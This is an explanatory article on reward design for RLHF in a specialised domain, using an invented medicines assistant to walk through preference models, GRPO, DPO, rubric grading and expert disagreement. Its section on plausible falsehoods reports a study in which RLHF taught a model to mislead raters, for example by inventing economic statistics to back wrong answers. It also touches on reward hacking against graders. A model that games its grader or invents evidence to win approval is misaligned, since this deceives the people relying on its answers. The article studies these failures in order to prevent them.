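# Designing rewards for a domain-specific RLHF pipeline: accuracy, safety, helpfulness and the penalty for false or off-topic answers

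## How reinforcement learning from human feedback works, and what changes in a specialised domain

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A model that has only been pretrained has learned to continue text, so it may respond to a question about the capital of France with more questions about capitals. Training it to imitate example answers and then applying RLHF teaches it to answer the question, and shifts its answers towards those that people rate highly. In reinforcement learning terms, the language model is the *policy*, a complete answer is the action it chooses, and the *reward* is a number that a *grader* assigns to that answer. Training adjusts the policy's weights to make high-reward answers more probable.

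Developers adopted RLHF because they could recognise good answers more easily than define them. A pharmacist, for example, can tell which of two explanations would better serve a worried patient without having a formula for it. In a specialised domain, though, experts can write down much of what matters, which changes the design of the reward.

The worked examples here concern an invented medicines assistant. It uses a national formulary to answer patients' questions. A formulary is a reference work that lists a country's medicines with their doses, interactions and cautions. All the numbers in the examples are also made up.

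### The three stages

The classic method comes from InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors and trained GPT-3 in three stages.

1. Supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. This dataset held about 13,000 prompts.
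2. Reward modelling. For 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. A ranking of four contains six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36. A second language model, with its final layer swapped for one that outputs a single number, learned from these comparisons to predict which answer people would prefer. This is the *reward model*.
3. Policy optimisation. The policy answered 31,000 prompts that carried no human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy to score higher.

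Contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from a supplied text, InstructGPT models added information that wasn't in the text 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

Ouyang and colleagues also acknowledged that when a user asked for something potentially harmful, their training labels put helpfulness first, while their final evaluation put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". They left the harder design problem to later work. That was perhaps tolerable for a general chatbot in 2022, but a medicines assistant built the same way would be trained to put helpfulness first and then judged mainly on truthfulness and harmlessness.

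### From comparisons to a number

A reward model has to get from "A is better than B" to a score for each answer. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. If the reward model gives the two answers scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

and the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the choice that the rater really made:

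loss = −ln P(chosen preferred to rejected)

Suppose a patient asks whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood-pressure tablets. Answer A warns that ibuprofen can work against the tablets and suggests asking a pharmacist about alternatives. Answer B says she can take it. A pharmacist prefers A, but the half-trained reward model scores A at 0.4 and B at 1.2. The difference is −0.8, so the predicted probability of the pharmacist's choice is 0.31 and the loss is 1.17. Training then raises A's score slightly and lowers B's. If the two scores end up swapped, the probability rises to 0.69 and the loss falls to 0.37. The strength of the adjustment is one minus the predicted probability, so it falls from 0.69 before the swap to 0.31 after it.

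The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding 5 to both changes nothing, so the scale has no natural zero below which an answer is worse than no answer. Ouyang and colleagues set a zero by convention, shifting the scores so that the contractors' own written answers averaged zero. A plain comparison also doesn't record how much better the preferred answer was. The pharmacist's vote for A counts the same whether B is slightly clumsy or could put someone in hospital, and if both answers are false, one is still marked as better.

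Disagreement among labellers also limits how accurately a reward model can predict their preferences. In Ouyang and colleagues' study, contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Reward models trained on some contractors' preferences predicted those of other contractors with 69.6% accuracy, only slightly below the 72.4% they achieved on the contractors they were trained on. This is good evidence that the models learned preferences the contractors shared, but it doesn't show that those preferences favour true answers.

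### Moving the policy

A raw reward of 0.6 may be excellent on a hard question and poor on an easy one, so the algorithm needs something to compare it with. InstructGPT used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a further network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced a cheaper method in *DeepSeekMath* (2024): Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It drops the extra network. The policy writes a group of answers to the same question, the grader scores them all, and the *advantage* of each answer is its distance from the group's average, measured in standard deviations:

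advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a patient asks the medicines assistant how long to leave between doses of paracetamol, and the policy writes four answers. Three give the interval in the formulary and get a reward of 1, while the fourth gives half that interval and gets 0. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

| Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
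|---|---|---|---|
| 1, correct | 1 | +0.25 | +0.58 |
| 2, correct | 1 | +0.25 | +0.58 |
| 3, correct | 1 | +0.25 | +0.58 |
| 4, false | 0 | −0.75 | −1.73 |

Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer receives that answer's advantage. The update makes the tokens of the first three answers more probable and those of the fourth less probable, and a clipping rule removes the incentive to move any token's probability far in one step. If only one of the four answers had been correct, its advantage would have been +1.73 and that of each other answer −0.58, so the update strongly reinforces a rare correct answer.

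If all four answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The formula would then divide zero by zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation, as in the formula *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives for right-or-wrong rewards.

GRPO therefore has the same weakness as the comparisons it resembles, because an answer's advantage is relative to its group. If all four answers are wrong but the grader scores one higher only for its phrasing, that answer gets a positive advantage and becomes more probable. The reward designer has to make sure that score differences within a group reflect the qualities the reward is meant to encourage.

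In *DeepSeekMath*, the policy wrote 64 answers to each of about 144,000 mathematics questions. Its score rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH benchmark. These figures are old, but the algorithm is still widely used.

Most versions of stage three include a brake, the *KL penalty*. Left to chase reward freely, a policy drifts towards answers unlike any that the reward model saw in training, and there the scores mean little. So the objective becomes

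average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's answer probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets the price of moving. For a single answer, the charge is β times the logarithm of the ratio between its new and old probabilities. If the starting model would write a certain answer once in a hundred tries and the policy now writes it once in ten, the logarithm of the ratio is 2.3. With β at 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, the charge is about 0.09, small beside a reward of 1. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted the penalty from the reward token by token. GRPO puts it in the loss as a separate term, which keeps it out of the advantage calculation.

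Some recent work omits the penalty, including *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which covers mathematical reasoning with software tools and takes its rewards from a rule-based checker. The omission is easier to defend there because a program that compares a final answer with the known solution stays reliable when the policy's style changes, while a language model grading medical prose might not. A medical or legal pipeline therefore probably has better reason to keep the penalty than a mathematical one.

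### Skipping the reward model

The three stages require training several models and generating many answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that the comparisons can train the policy directly. For any given reward, the policy that maximises the objective above assigns each answer the starting model's probability multiplied by e^(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving this equation for the reward gives β times the logarithm of (policy probability / starting-model probability), plus a term that depends only on the question.

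That last term is practically impossible to compute, because it sums over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same question, and in the difference the term cancels. What remains is a loss with no separate reward model in it:

loss = −ln σ( β × ln(chosen ratio) − β × ln(rejected ratio) )

Each ratio is the policy's probability for that answer divided by the starting model's, and σ is the same S-shaped function as before, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the pharmacist's preferred answer and halves the probability of the other, the loss falls to 0.626 with β at 0.1. Pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order have the largest effect on the update.

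Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) doesn't require generating answers during training, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits it with simpler implementation and steadier training. Rafailov and colleagues found it at least as good as PPO on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. However, the standard version learns from a fixed set of pairs, so it doesn't correct a false claim that the policy picks up during training if the claim appears in none of them. DPO also uses the Bradley–Terry comparison, so it has no zero point and doesn't measure how much better one answer is than another. A team with a few thousand expert comparisons about tone could sensibly start with DPO, but setting the size of the penalty for a false dose requires a numerical reward.

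### Where human judgement enters now

*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) still describes RLHF as the dominant approach to aligning models with human preferences. Developers have also added training on *verifiable rewards*, where a program checks whether an answer is right. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024 that used about a million examples for the model to imitate, about a million preference pairs, and then a short round of reinforcement learning on some 10,000 prompts with checkable answers.

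Medical and legal questions fall between the two. A program can check a dose against a table, but not whether a patient would understand the explanation. Developers increasingly grade such answers with rubrics, lists of written criteria that a language model applies to each answer. Lambert calls rubric-based training established for skills such as scientific reasoning and factuality. In the recipes he describes, a language model often drafts the criteria, sometimes from a reference answer, so the expert may write the criteria, supply the reference answer, or correct the draft. In each case, she contributes her judgement before the policy has written anything, and the grader can then apply it to every answer produced in training.

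The shift is partly due to cost. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a single human preference judgement costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a language model's costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb for quality is that human data are noisy but have little bias, while machine judgements are consistent but biased. Noise tends to average out over thousands of comparisons, but bias remains, and a policy under optimisation will learn to exploit it, which is known as reward hacking. Experts therefore still have to check the grader. Comparisons also remain useful for qualities that nobody has managed to put into a criterion.

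### What a specialised domain changes

InstructGPT's reward model learned from the prompts OpenAI's customers typed. Open-ended writing made up 45.6% of those prompts, and closed question answering, where the answer should come from a supplied text, just 2.6%. Closed question answering is most of the medicines assistant's work. This makes the reward easier to assign, because a grader can check an answer against the formulary entry and mark the dose right or wrong. In law, a grader can similarly check whether a cited statute contains the provision.

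A specialised domain also rules out ordinary raters. Most people can judge whether a poem is charming or a summary is readable, but someone without relevant training who compares two confident paragraphs about a drug interaction will go by fluency, length and tone. A reward model fitted to those votes will learn to reward the same qualities. High agreement between such raters would not help, since they may well agree on the wrong answer. Experts are scarce and expensive, which is another reason to have them work on criteria and hard cases rather than rank thousands of pairs.

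Errors also differ greatly in how much harm they do. A medical assistant that forgets to mention that a tablet may cause a dry mouth does little harm, but one that misplaces a decimal point in a child's dose may kill the child. Similarly, a legal assistant that phrases a letter badly does less harm than one that misses the last day for filing a claim. A reward that penalises all these errors equally will train the policy to make fewer errors overall, even if that means making a serious one to avoid two minor ones.

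A specialised domain also limits the assistant's *scope*, the set of questions it is meant to answer. A general chatbot has hardly any such limit. The developers of the medicines assistant sort incoming questions into four kinds before they design any reward.

| Kind of question | Example | What the developers want |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | How long should I leave between doses of paracetamol? | The formulary's answer, in plain words |
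| Unanswerable from its sources | Which of these two hay fever tablets will suit me better? | An admission that the formulary does not settle it, and a pointer to someone who can help |
| Dangerous | I've taken twelve paracetamol since breakfast. Can I wait until tomorrow to see someone? | Urgent direction to emergency help, before anything else |
| Out of scope | Can my employer ask what medicines I take? | A brief statement that this is outside its remit, and where to ask |

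Preference training as practised in 2022 would handle the first row tolerably and the others badly. Lay raters will often prefer a confident recommendation of one hay fever tablet to an honest admission that the formulary doesn't contain the answer, and they will often prefer a fluent paragraph of employment law to a polite redirection. The categories also overlap. The formulary may well have an entry on paracetamol overdose, so the question in the third row is in a sense answerable. A grader that checked only for agreement with that entry could give full marks to an answer that left the emergency number until the last line.

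The training questions also have to include all four kinds. If every question in a GRPO run has its answer in the formulary, saying "I don't know" never earns more than a correct answer, and the policy learns to answer everything.

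## Writing down what a good answer is and collecting expert judgements

The developers of the medicines assistant want its answers to be accurate, safe, helpful and on topic. Two pharmacists can agree on all four goals and still mark the same answer differently. One may think a safe answer lists every known risk of a medicine, while the other thinks a long list frightens patients out of taking tablets they need. Their judgements won't be much use in training until someone turns these goals into criteria specific enough that both pharmacists would usually give the same mark.

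### Finding the criteria

*LexReward* (Cai, Dai and colleagues, 2026) defines what a good answer is in Chinese law by merging two lists from legal experts. For the first, the experts stated from their own knowledge what a good legal answer requires. For the second, they compared several language models' answers to benchmark questions with reference answers and noted what had gone wrong.

A lawyer who writes down the requirements from memory may not think to include "doesn't invent a defendant", because no competent colleague would do that. But a list drawn only from model errors leaves out mistakes that today's models don't make. The list that combines both sources has three dimensions.

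| Dimension | What it covers | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Style | How the answer is worded | Precise legal terms, objective language, cohesion between sentences, clear sentence structure, normal combinations of words |
| Element | What the answer contains | Subjects (the parties and their roles), facts, statutes, decisions |
| Chain | How the reasoning connects the facts to the conclusion | Order, completeness, correctness, no repetition |

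An answer can therefore satisfy Element by naming the right statute and reaching the right decision, but still lose marks on Chain for skipping the step between them.

Most of the effort goes into wording the criteria under these headings. For statutes, Cai and colleagues instruct the grader to give very little credit for "according to relevant law", somewhat more for the name of a law, high credit for the name with an article number, and the highest credit if the answer also explains the rule. Two lawyers could apply that scale with little discussion, but they would need much more to agree on how to apply "cites appropriate authority".

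Cai and colleagues checked the criteria by using them to pick the best of five models' answers. On a test of statute, charge and sentence prediction, case analysis and calculation, picking by the Element criteria gave an average score of 60.3, compared with an average of 49.6 across the five models. Picking by statutes alone achieved nearly all of that gain, with a score of 60.0, while picking by subjects alone gave 49.6, no better than the average. A team that copies the method should run the same check, since a criterion its experts consider essential may not help separate good answers from bad ones.

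The method transfers to other domains better than the categories do. Cai and colleagues measure Style by how closely an answer resembles real Chinese court judgments, including their average sentence length of about 65 characters. If a medicines assistant wrote like its formulary, its answers would be accurate, but most patients would find them unreadable. Cai and colleagues also trained a separate reward model for each of the three dimensions and left open how to weight them.

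### Giving each criterion a weight

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians across 60 countries helped to develop it. Physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation and gave each criterion between −10 and +10 points, with positive points for what a good answer contains and negative points for faults. A grader adds up the points for all the criteria an answer meets, divides the sum by the total positive points available, and counts any result below 0 as 0.

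In *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) tested their own company's assistant on HealthBench and published some of the grading. In one conversation, a clinician reports that a patient with haemophilia is still bleeding into a joint after treatment and has falling blood pressure.

| Criterion | Points | Did the answer meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | No |
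| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | Yes |
| Mentions fluid resuscitation | +7 | Yes |
| Recommends a specific dose of clotting factor | +8 | No |

The answer earned −3 out of a possible 25 points on these four criteria, so its score was 0. The two criteria about emergency help combine into a three-step scale. An answer gains 10 points for an early instruction to call for help, gains none for a late one, and loses 10 for leaving it out.

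Positive criteria also favour long answers, because each extra sentence is another chance to meet one. *InclusionMed* (2026) explains that HealthBench Professional, a later set of 525 cases from clinicians, adjusts its scores for length.

*GAPS* (2025), which presents a competing benchmark, objects that HealthBench's physicians chose and weighted criteria without a transparent rationale, and that nothing formally links a criterion to medical evidence. A team building a medicines assistant can easily meet much of this objection by citing the relevant formulary entry for each factual criterion, although setting the weights still requires a judgement about harm. When an entry changes, the team can use the citations to find every criterion that has gone out of date. *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (2026) describes software that drafts rubrics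 using such references, including the British National Formulary.

Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) made that judgement more orderly in *PRBench*, a law and finance benchmark with 1,100 questions and 19,356 criteria from 182 professionals. The weights also run from −10 to +10, but the expert has to choose a severity level before choosing a number. "Critically important" covers 8 to 10 and means that an answer without the element fails. "Important" covers 4 to 7 and means that the element makes the answer materially better, but an answer could be acceptable without it. An expert who hesitates between 7 and 8 therefore has to decide whether an answer without the element would fail.

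Akyürek and colleagues also gave their experts rules for writing criteria:

- The criterion is itself correct and precise.
- No two criteria penalise the same mistake, and together they cover everything a perfect answer needs.
- Each criterion checks one thing.
- The mark is yes or no, and most readers would give the same one.
- The criterion contains all the information that the marker needs.

*Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) has similar rules for questions about patient records, and requires each criterion to state the actual value. "The answer correctly cites creatinine as 0.9 mg/dL" is acceptable, but "mentions the creatinine value" isn't, because an answer with the wrong value would pass. The rule that each criterion should check only one thing matters especially in training, because Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues found in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*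 (2026) that graders credited answers that met only part of a compound criterion.

Writing a rubric for every question takes a lot of expert time. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) avoids this by applying the same clinician-reviewed criteria to every conversation, including criteria on drug interactions, contraindications and urgent symptoms. But a general criterion can't specify which interaction an answer should mention. The developers of the medicines assistant therefore combine a fixed set of criteria for tone, emergencies and scope with a few factual criteria for each question.

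### A rubric for one question

Suppose a patient writes, "I take ramipril for my blood pressure. Can I take ibuprofen for a sore back?" The entry in the invented formulary warns that ibuprofen can make ramipril less effective and that the combination can harm the kidneys. It advises patients to ask a pharmacist or doctor before taking both, and suggests paracetamol instead. A pharmacist turns the entry into six criteria.

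| | Criterion | Quality | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | States that ibuprofen can make ramipril less effective | Accuracy | +7 |
| 2 | States that taking both can harm the kidneys | Accuracy | +8 |
| 3 | Tells the patient to ask a pharmacist or doctor before taking ibuprofen | Safety | +10 |
| 4 | Names paracetamol as an alternative | Helpfulness | +5 |
| 5 | Tells the patient that she can take both without asking anyone | Safety | −10 |
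| 6 | Gives advice on anything except whether to take ibuprofen and what else to take for the pain | On topic | −3 |

The policy answers that ibuprofen can stop ramipril working properly, that she should ask her pharmacist first, that paracetamol might be a better choice, and that cutting down on salt helps with blood pressure. This answer meets criteria 1, 3, 4 and 6, so it scores 19 points out of 30, or 0.63.

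Criterion 6 originally read "contains irrelevant advice". When two pharmacists tried it on this answer, one ticked it because the patient hadn't asked about salt, and the other left it blank because salt affects blood pressure. The original wording allowed both readings, and the new wording removes the ambiguity. The team found the problem only because two people had marked the same answer.

The rubric can also give an answer with unsafe advice the same score as a safe one, and rewording the criteria won't fix this. An answer could give both warnings, name paracetamol, and then tell the patient that she can take ibuprofen for a few days without asking anyone. It would score 10 out of 30, the same as an answer that only tells her to ask her pharmacist. The rubric therefore needs separate rules for combining the criteria into one score.

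### Four ways to judge an answer

Marking criteria is one way for an expert to judge an answer. The main alternatives differ in what a grader can learn from them and how much of the expert's time they take. The last column ranks this time only roughly, because it depends on the length of the answer and how much the expert has to look up.

| Form | What the expert does | What a grader can learn | Expert time |
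|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise preference | Picks the better of two answers | Which is better overall, without the reason or the size of the difference | Low |
| Rating per criterion | Marks each criterion as met or unmet | Which qualities the answer has and lacks | Medium, plus the time to write the rubric |
| Marking of errors | Highlights each false or harmful passage and rates its severity | Where the fault is and how much it matters | High |
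| Written correction | Rewrites the answer | What a right answer would have been | Highest |

Akyürek and colleagues criticise benchmarks built on preference rankings as coarse, noisy and hard to interpret. Marking the errors in an answer shows whether it is true, which a preference doesn't. But it misses omissions, because an annotator can't highlight something the answer never mentions, such as the kidneys.

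A written correction is expensive, but the team can use it both as an example for supervised fine-tuning and, alongside the original answer, as half of a preference pair. Because the two versions differ mainly in the error, a model trained on the pair is less likely to learn a preference for something else, such as length or tone.

For the medicines assistant, pharmacists could sensibly mark most of the answers they see against the criteria, highlight errors in any answer that contains a dose or a drug interaction, correct only the worst answers, and compare pairs of answers only for tone.

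### How far experts agree

Carefully written criteria reduce disagreement between experts but don't remove it. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians of whether a model's answer met a criterion. At least two physicians judged each answer-criterion pair, and they disagreed on 22.5% of pairs.

That looks better than it is, because some agreement comes from chance. The physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two people who ticked 77% of boxes at random would disagree on only about 35% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

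κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The HealthBench totals give a kappa of roughly 0.36. For PRBench, Akyürek and colleagues had two experts mark answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 101 tasks and report a kappa of 0.589. The comparison is loose because the subjects, answers and experts all differ, but part of the gap may come from the criteria. The HealthBench marks cover 34 general criteria that physicians applied across thousands of conversations, whereas each PRBench criterion applies to a single question.

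Experts agree much more readily on whether a criterion is sound than on whether an answer meets it. Independent experts endorsed 93.9% of PRBench's criteria, but the kappa for applying criteria to answers was only 0.589. A team that only asks colleagues to approve its rubrics will therefore overestimate how consistently those colleagues would apply them.

Differences between physicians and between criteria explain little of the disagreement in HealthBench. The identity of the physician accounted for 2.4% of the variation in marks, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual markers lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Replacing a strict pharmacist with a lenient one would probably not reduce disagreement much. Differences between the 34 criteria accounted for at most 6.9% of the variation in disagreement.

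Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or lacked context, compared with 13.4% where the medicine itself was unsettled and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. Physicians therefore seem able to agree that the evidence is unclear. The higher disagreement when information is missing suggests adding the patient's age and other medicines to a training question, or writing a criterion that rewards asking for them. The gain would be modest, because these categories explained only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. Some of the remaining variation may come from physicians judging the same case differently on different occasions. No HealthBench physician marked the same case twice, but Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-read biopsies with atypical cells repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

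Most disagreements in HealthBench are ties with no majority to follow, because exactly two physicians marked 94.1% of the cases. If a team keeps one of the two marks at random, a reward model trained on those labels learns one physician's opinion as if it were fact. Measured against those labels, even a grader that matches both physicians wherever they agree will appear wrong on about 11% of cases, half of the 22.5% where they disagree.

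When two pharmacists disagree, it is better to keep both marks. For safety criteria, the developers of the medicines assistant bring in a third pharmacist and record the reason for the decision. For minor criteria, they store a tie as 0.5, and if a criterion keeps producing ties, they rewrite or drop it.

### Why raters accept plausible falsehoods

Raters can also agree that a fluent but false answer is good, especially if they don't have time to check it. Training on their approval teaches the policy to write more answers like it.

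Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to measure this effect. In their main task, a 7-billion-parameter model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. They trained the model with PPO against one of two reward models. One was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public chooses between two models' answers, and the other on people's judgements of arguments like these. Thirty-five raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to judge each answer with access to the passage. In a second task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct.

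| Task and training reward | Change in rater approval | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Passage questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three, so the higher approval was mostly undeserved. After RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence more believable. In one case it supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with made-up economic statistics, and a rater cited those statistics as a reason to agree.

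These numbers are now mainly of historical interest. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and concluded that much of the result may be due to major bugs that made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. They don't dispute that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, so the concern remains, but the size of the effect is unknown.

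The raters in the experiment had three minutes, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read. Having the source was therefore of limited use to them. Giving raters both the source and enough time to read it is a reasonable remedy, though Wen and colleagues didn't test whether longer sessions would have helped.

Checking claims against a source is quick for a medicines assistant because a formulary entry is short. The pharmacist sees the answer next to the relevant entry, points to the line that supports or contradicts each factual claim, and can mark a claim as "can't tell". The developers pay her by the hour so that checking doesn't reduce her pay. This method doesn't help with claims that the formulary doesn't cover, so "can't tell" is usually the right mark for them.

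### Choosing the training questions

Rubrics and careful raters can only improve behaviour that the training questions bring out. Akyürek and colleagues asked their experts for questions from their own work or from clients, and discouraged exam-style ones. In 47% of the legal tasks, the person asking isn't an expert. HealthBench groups its conversations into seven themes, including emergency referrals, missing context and responding under uncertainty, none of which a test of medical facts would cover well.

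For a set of 10,000 questions, again with invented numbers, the developers of the medicines assistant choose this mix:

| Kind of question | Number | Where the questions come from |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 5,500 | Questions that patients ask in pharmacies, including 1,500 that lack a needed detail such as a child's age |
| Unanswerable from its sources | 2,000 | Comparisons that the formulary doesn't make, and ordinary questions with the relevant entry withheld |
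| Dangerous | 1,500 | Overdoses, severe reactions, and urgent symptoms that a patient mentions in passing |
| Out of scope | 1,000 | Employment law, veterinary medicines, diet plans |

These proportions deliberately differ from those in the questions patients will send. If one real question in 200 is dangerous, a representative sample of 10,000 would contain only 50, too few to cover the many ways patients describe an emergency. But if 15% of the training questions are dangerous, the policy may learn to classify harmless questions as dangerous too. The answerable group therefore includes harmless questions that sound alarming, such as "What's the most paracetamol I can take in a day?"

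Each kind of question also needs its own type of rubric. For the question about which of two hay fever tablets will suit a patient better, a rubric that only lists facts about the tablets would give zero to an answer that admits the formulary doesn't settle the question. The rubric has to give most of its points for that admission and for saying where to get advice, and deduct points for recommending either tablet.

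Someone must classify each question before anyone can write its rubric, and experts will disagree about the classification too. In HealthBench, physicians disagreed most on context-seeking (30.0% of cases) and emergency referrals (25.8%), the themes closest to the boundaries that matter here. Two pharmacists therefore label every question independently, and if either calls it dangerous, a third reviews it before it enters the training set.

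## Building graders that score each criterion

The developers of the medicines assistant have 10,000 training questions. If the policy writes 16 answers to each and a typical rubric has eight criteria, grading every answer once requires 1.28 million marks. No team of pharmacists could do that, so an automatic grader has to, and the pharmacists spend their time building and checking it. The grader can give credit for a criterion that the answer doesn't meet (a *false pass*) or withhold credit for one that it does (a *false fail*).

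### Three kinds of grader

| Grader | What it can judge | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program or answer key | Anything with a fixed right answer, such as a dose or an article number | Almost nothing per answer, but experts have to write the key | Fails right answers in an unexpected form |
| Trained reward model | Qualities that people recognise but struggle to define, such as tone | Thousands of comparisons to train, then one quick calculation per answer | Scores length and formatting as if they were quality |
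| Language model with a rubric | Any criterion that an expert can put into words | Usually less than a cent per mark, plus the experts' time for the rubric | Passes answers that only seem to meet the criterion |

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. On one set of mathematics problems, a program that compared answers with a key rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model grading the same set rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. In a separate test, a mathematical reward model accepted 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

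These are tendencies, and Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a grader's errors depends more on what it checks and who built it than on its type. For example, a program that searches for the word "pharmacist" would wrongly pass an answer that tells the patient not to consult her pharmacist. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that some language models leaned towards false passes and others towards false fails on rubric items from HealthBench and a chemistry test.

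The medicines assistant can use all three kinds of grader. A program checks doses and intervals against the formulary, a language model given the relevant entry grades the warnings and safety advice, and a reward model scores tone. Longer answers also need claim-by-claim fact checking.

### One score per criterion or one for the whole list

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B on rubrics for about 20,000 medical questions. GPT-4o wrote each rubric from the question and a reference answer, and labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The rubrics had 7.5 criteria on average. The policy wrote 16 answers to each question, the smaller GPT-4o mini graded them, and GRPO updated the policy.

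Gunjal and colleagues compared two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. In the explicit version, the grader marks each criterion separately, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. The weights are 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. In the implicit version, the grader reads the whole rubric and gives the answer one score from 1 to 10.

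The implicit version did best overall. On HealthBench, it did up to 31% better, in relative terms, than a grader that gave scores from 1 to 10 without a rubric. A fixed list of four general criteria, such as "the response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each question.

The ibuprofen rubric suggests why a single score might work better. With separate marks, the answer that ended with unsafe advice still earned 10 points out of 30. A grader that reads the whole list and gives one score can recognise that the last sentence undoes the warnings, and score the answer 2 out of 10. But it could also overweight the warnings and give the answer a 7, and the developers couldn't tell which criterion it had misjudged. Separate marks let them compare the grader with a pharmacist on each criterion. For a medicines assistant, that probably matters more than the extra performance, especially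 since rules for combining the marks can penalise the dangerous answer.

Marking each criterion separately takes more computation. With 16 answers and 7.5 criteria, the explicit version needs 120 judgements per question, compared with 16 for the implicit one. Asking for all the marks in a single call avoids most of the extra computation, but the grader's mark for one criterion may then influence its marks for the others.

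Gunjal and colleagues also trained policies on 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested them on 1,000 others.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Score from 1 to 10, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Score from 1 to 10, compared with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
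| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A model with a good reference answer can therefore draft rubrics about as useful as the physicians' own, so pharmacists could spend their time on reference answers and corrections. In another comparison, removing the importance labels from the rubrics raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls made no difference. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that the generated pitfalls were too vague to penalise much. The result is weak evidence against careful weighting, because an average over 1,000 conversations barely reflects rare, dangerous errors.

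GPT-4o mini graded the answers both in training and in the HealthBench evaluation, so some of the gains may come from learning to score well with that grader. The same method raised scores by up to 7% in relative terms on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test where scores depend much less on a grader's biases.

The reference answer may matter even more when a model writes a new rubric for every question as it grades. In *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-8B correctly picked the best of several answers 57.0% of the time without a rubric, but 50.6% of the time with rubrics it had written from the question alone. The rubrics often left out what separated the answers, or imposed rigid requirements that didn't fit them. Using one reusable guide per subject instead raised accuracy to 70.5%. Each guide was developed from 100 example cases and sets out how to compare answers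 and what to prioritise.

### Training reward models on rubric scores

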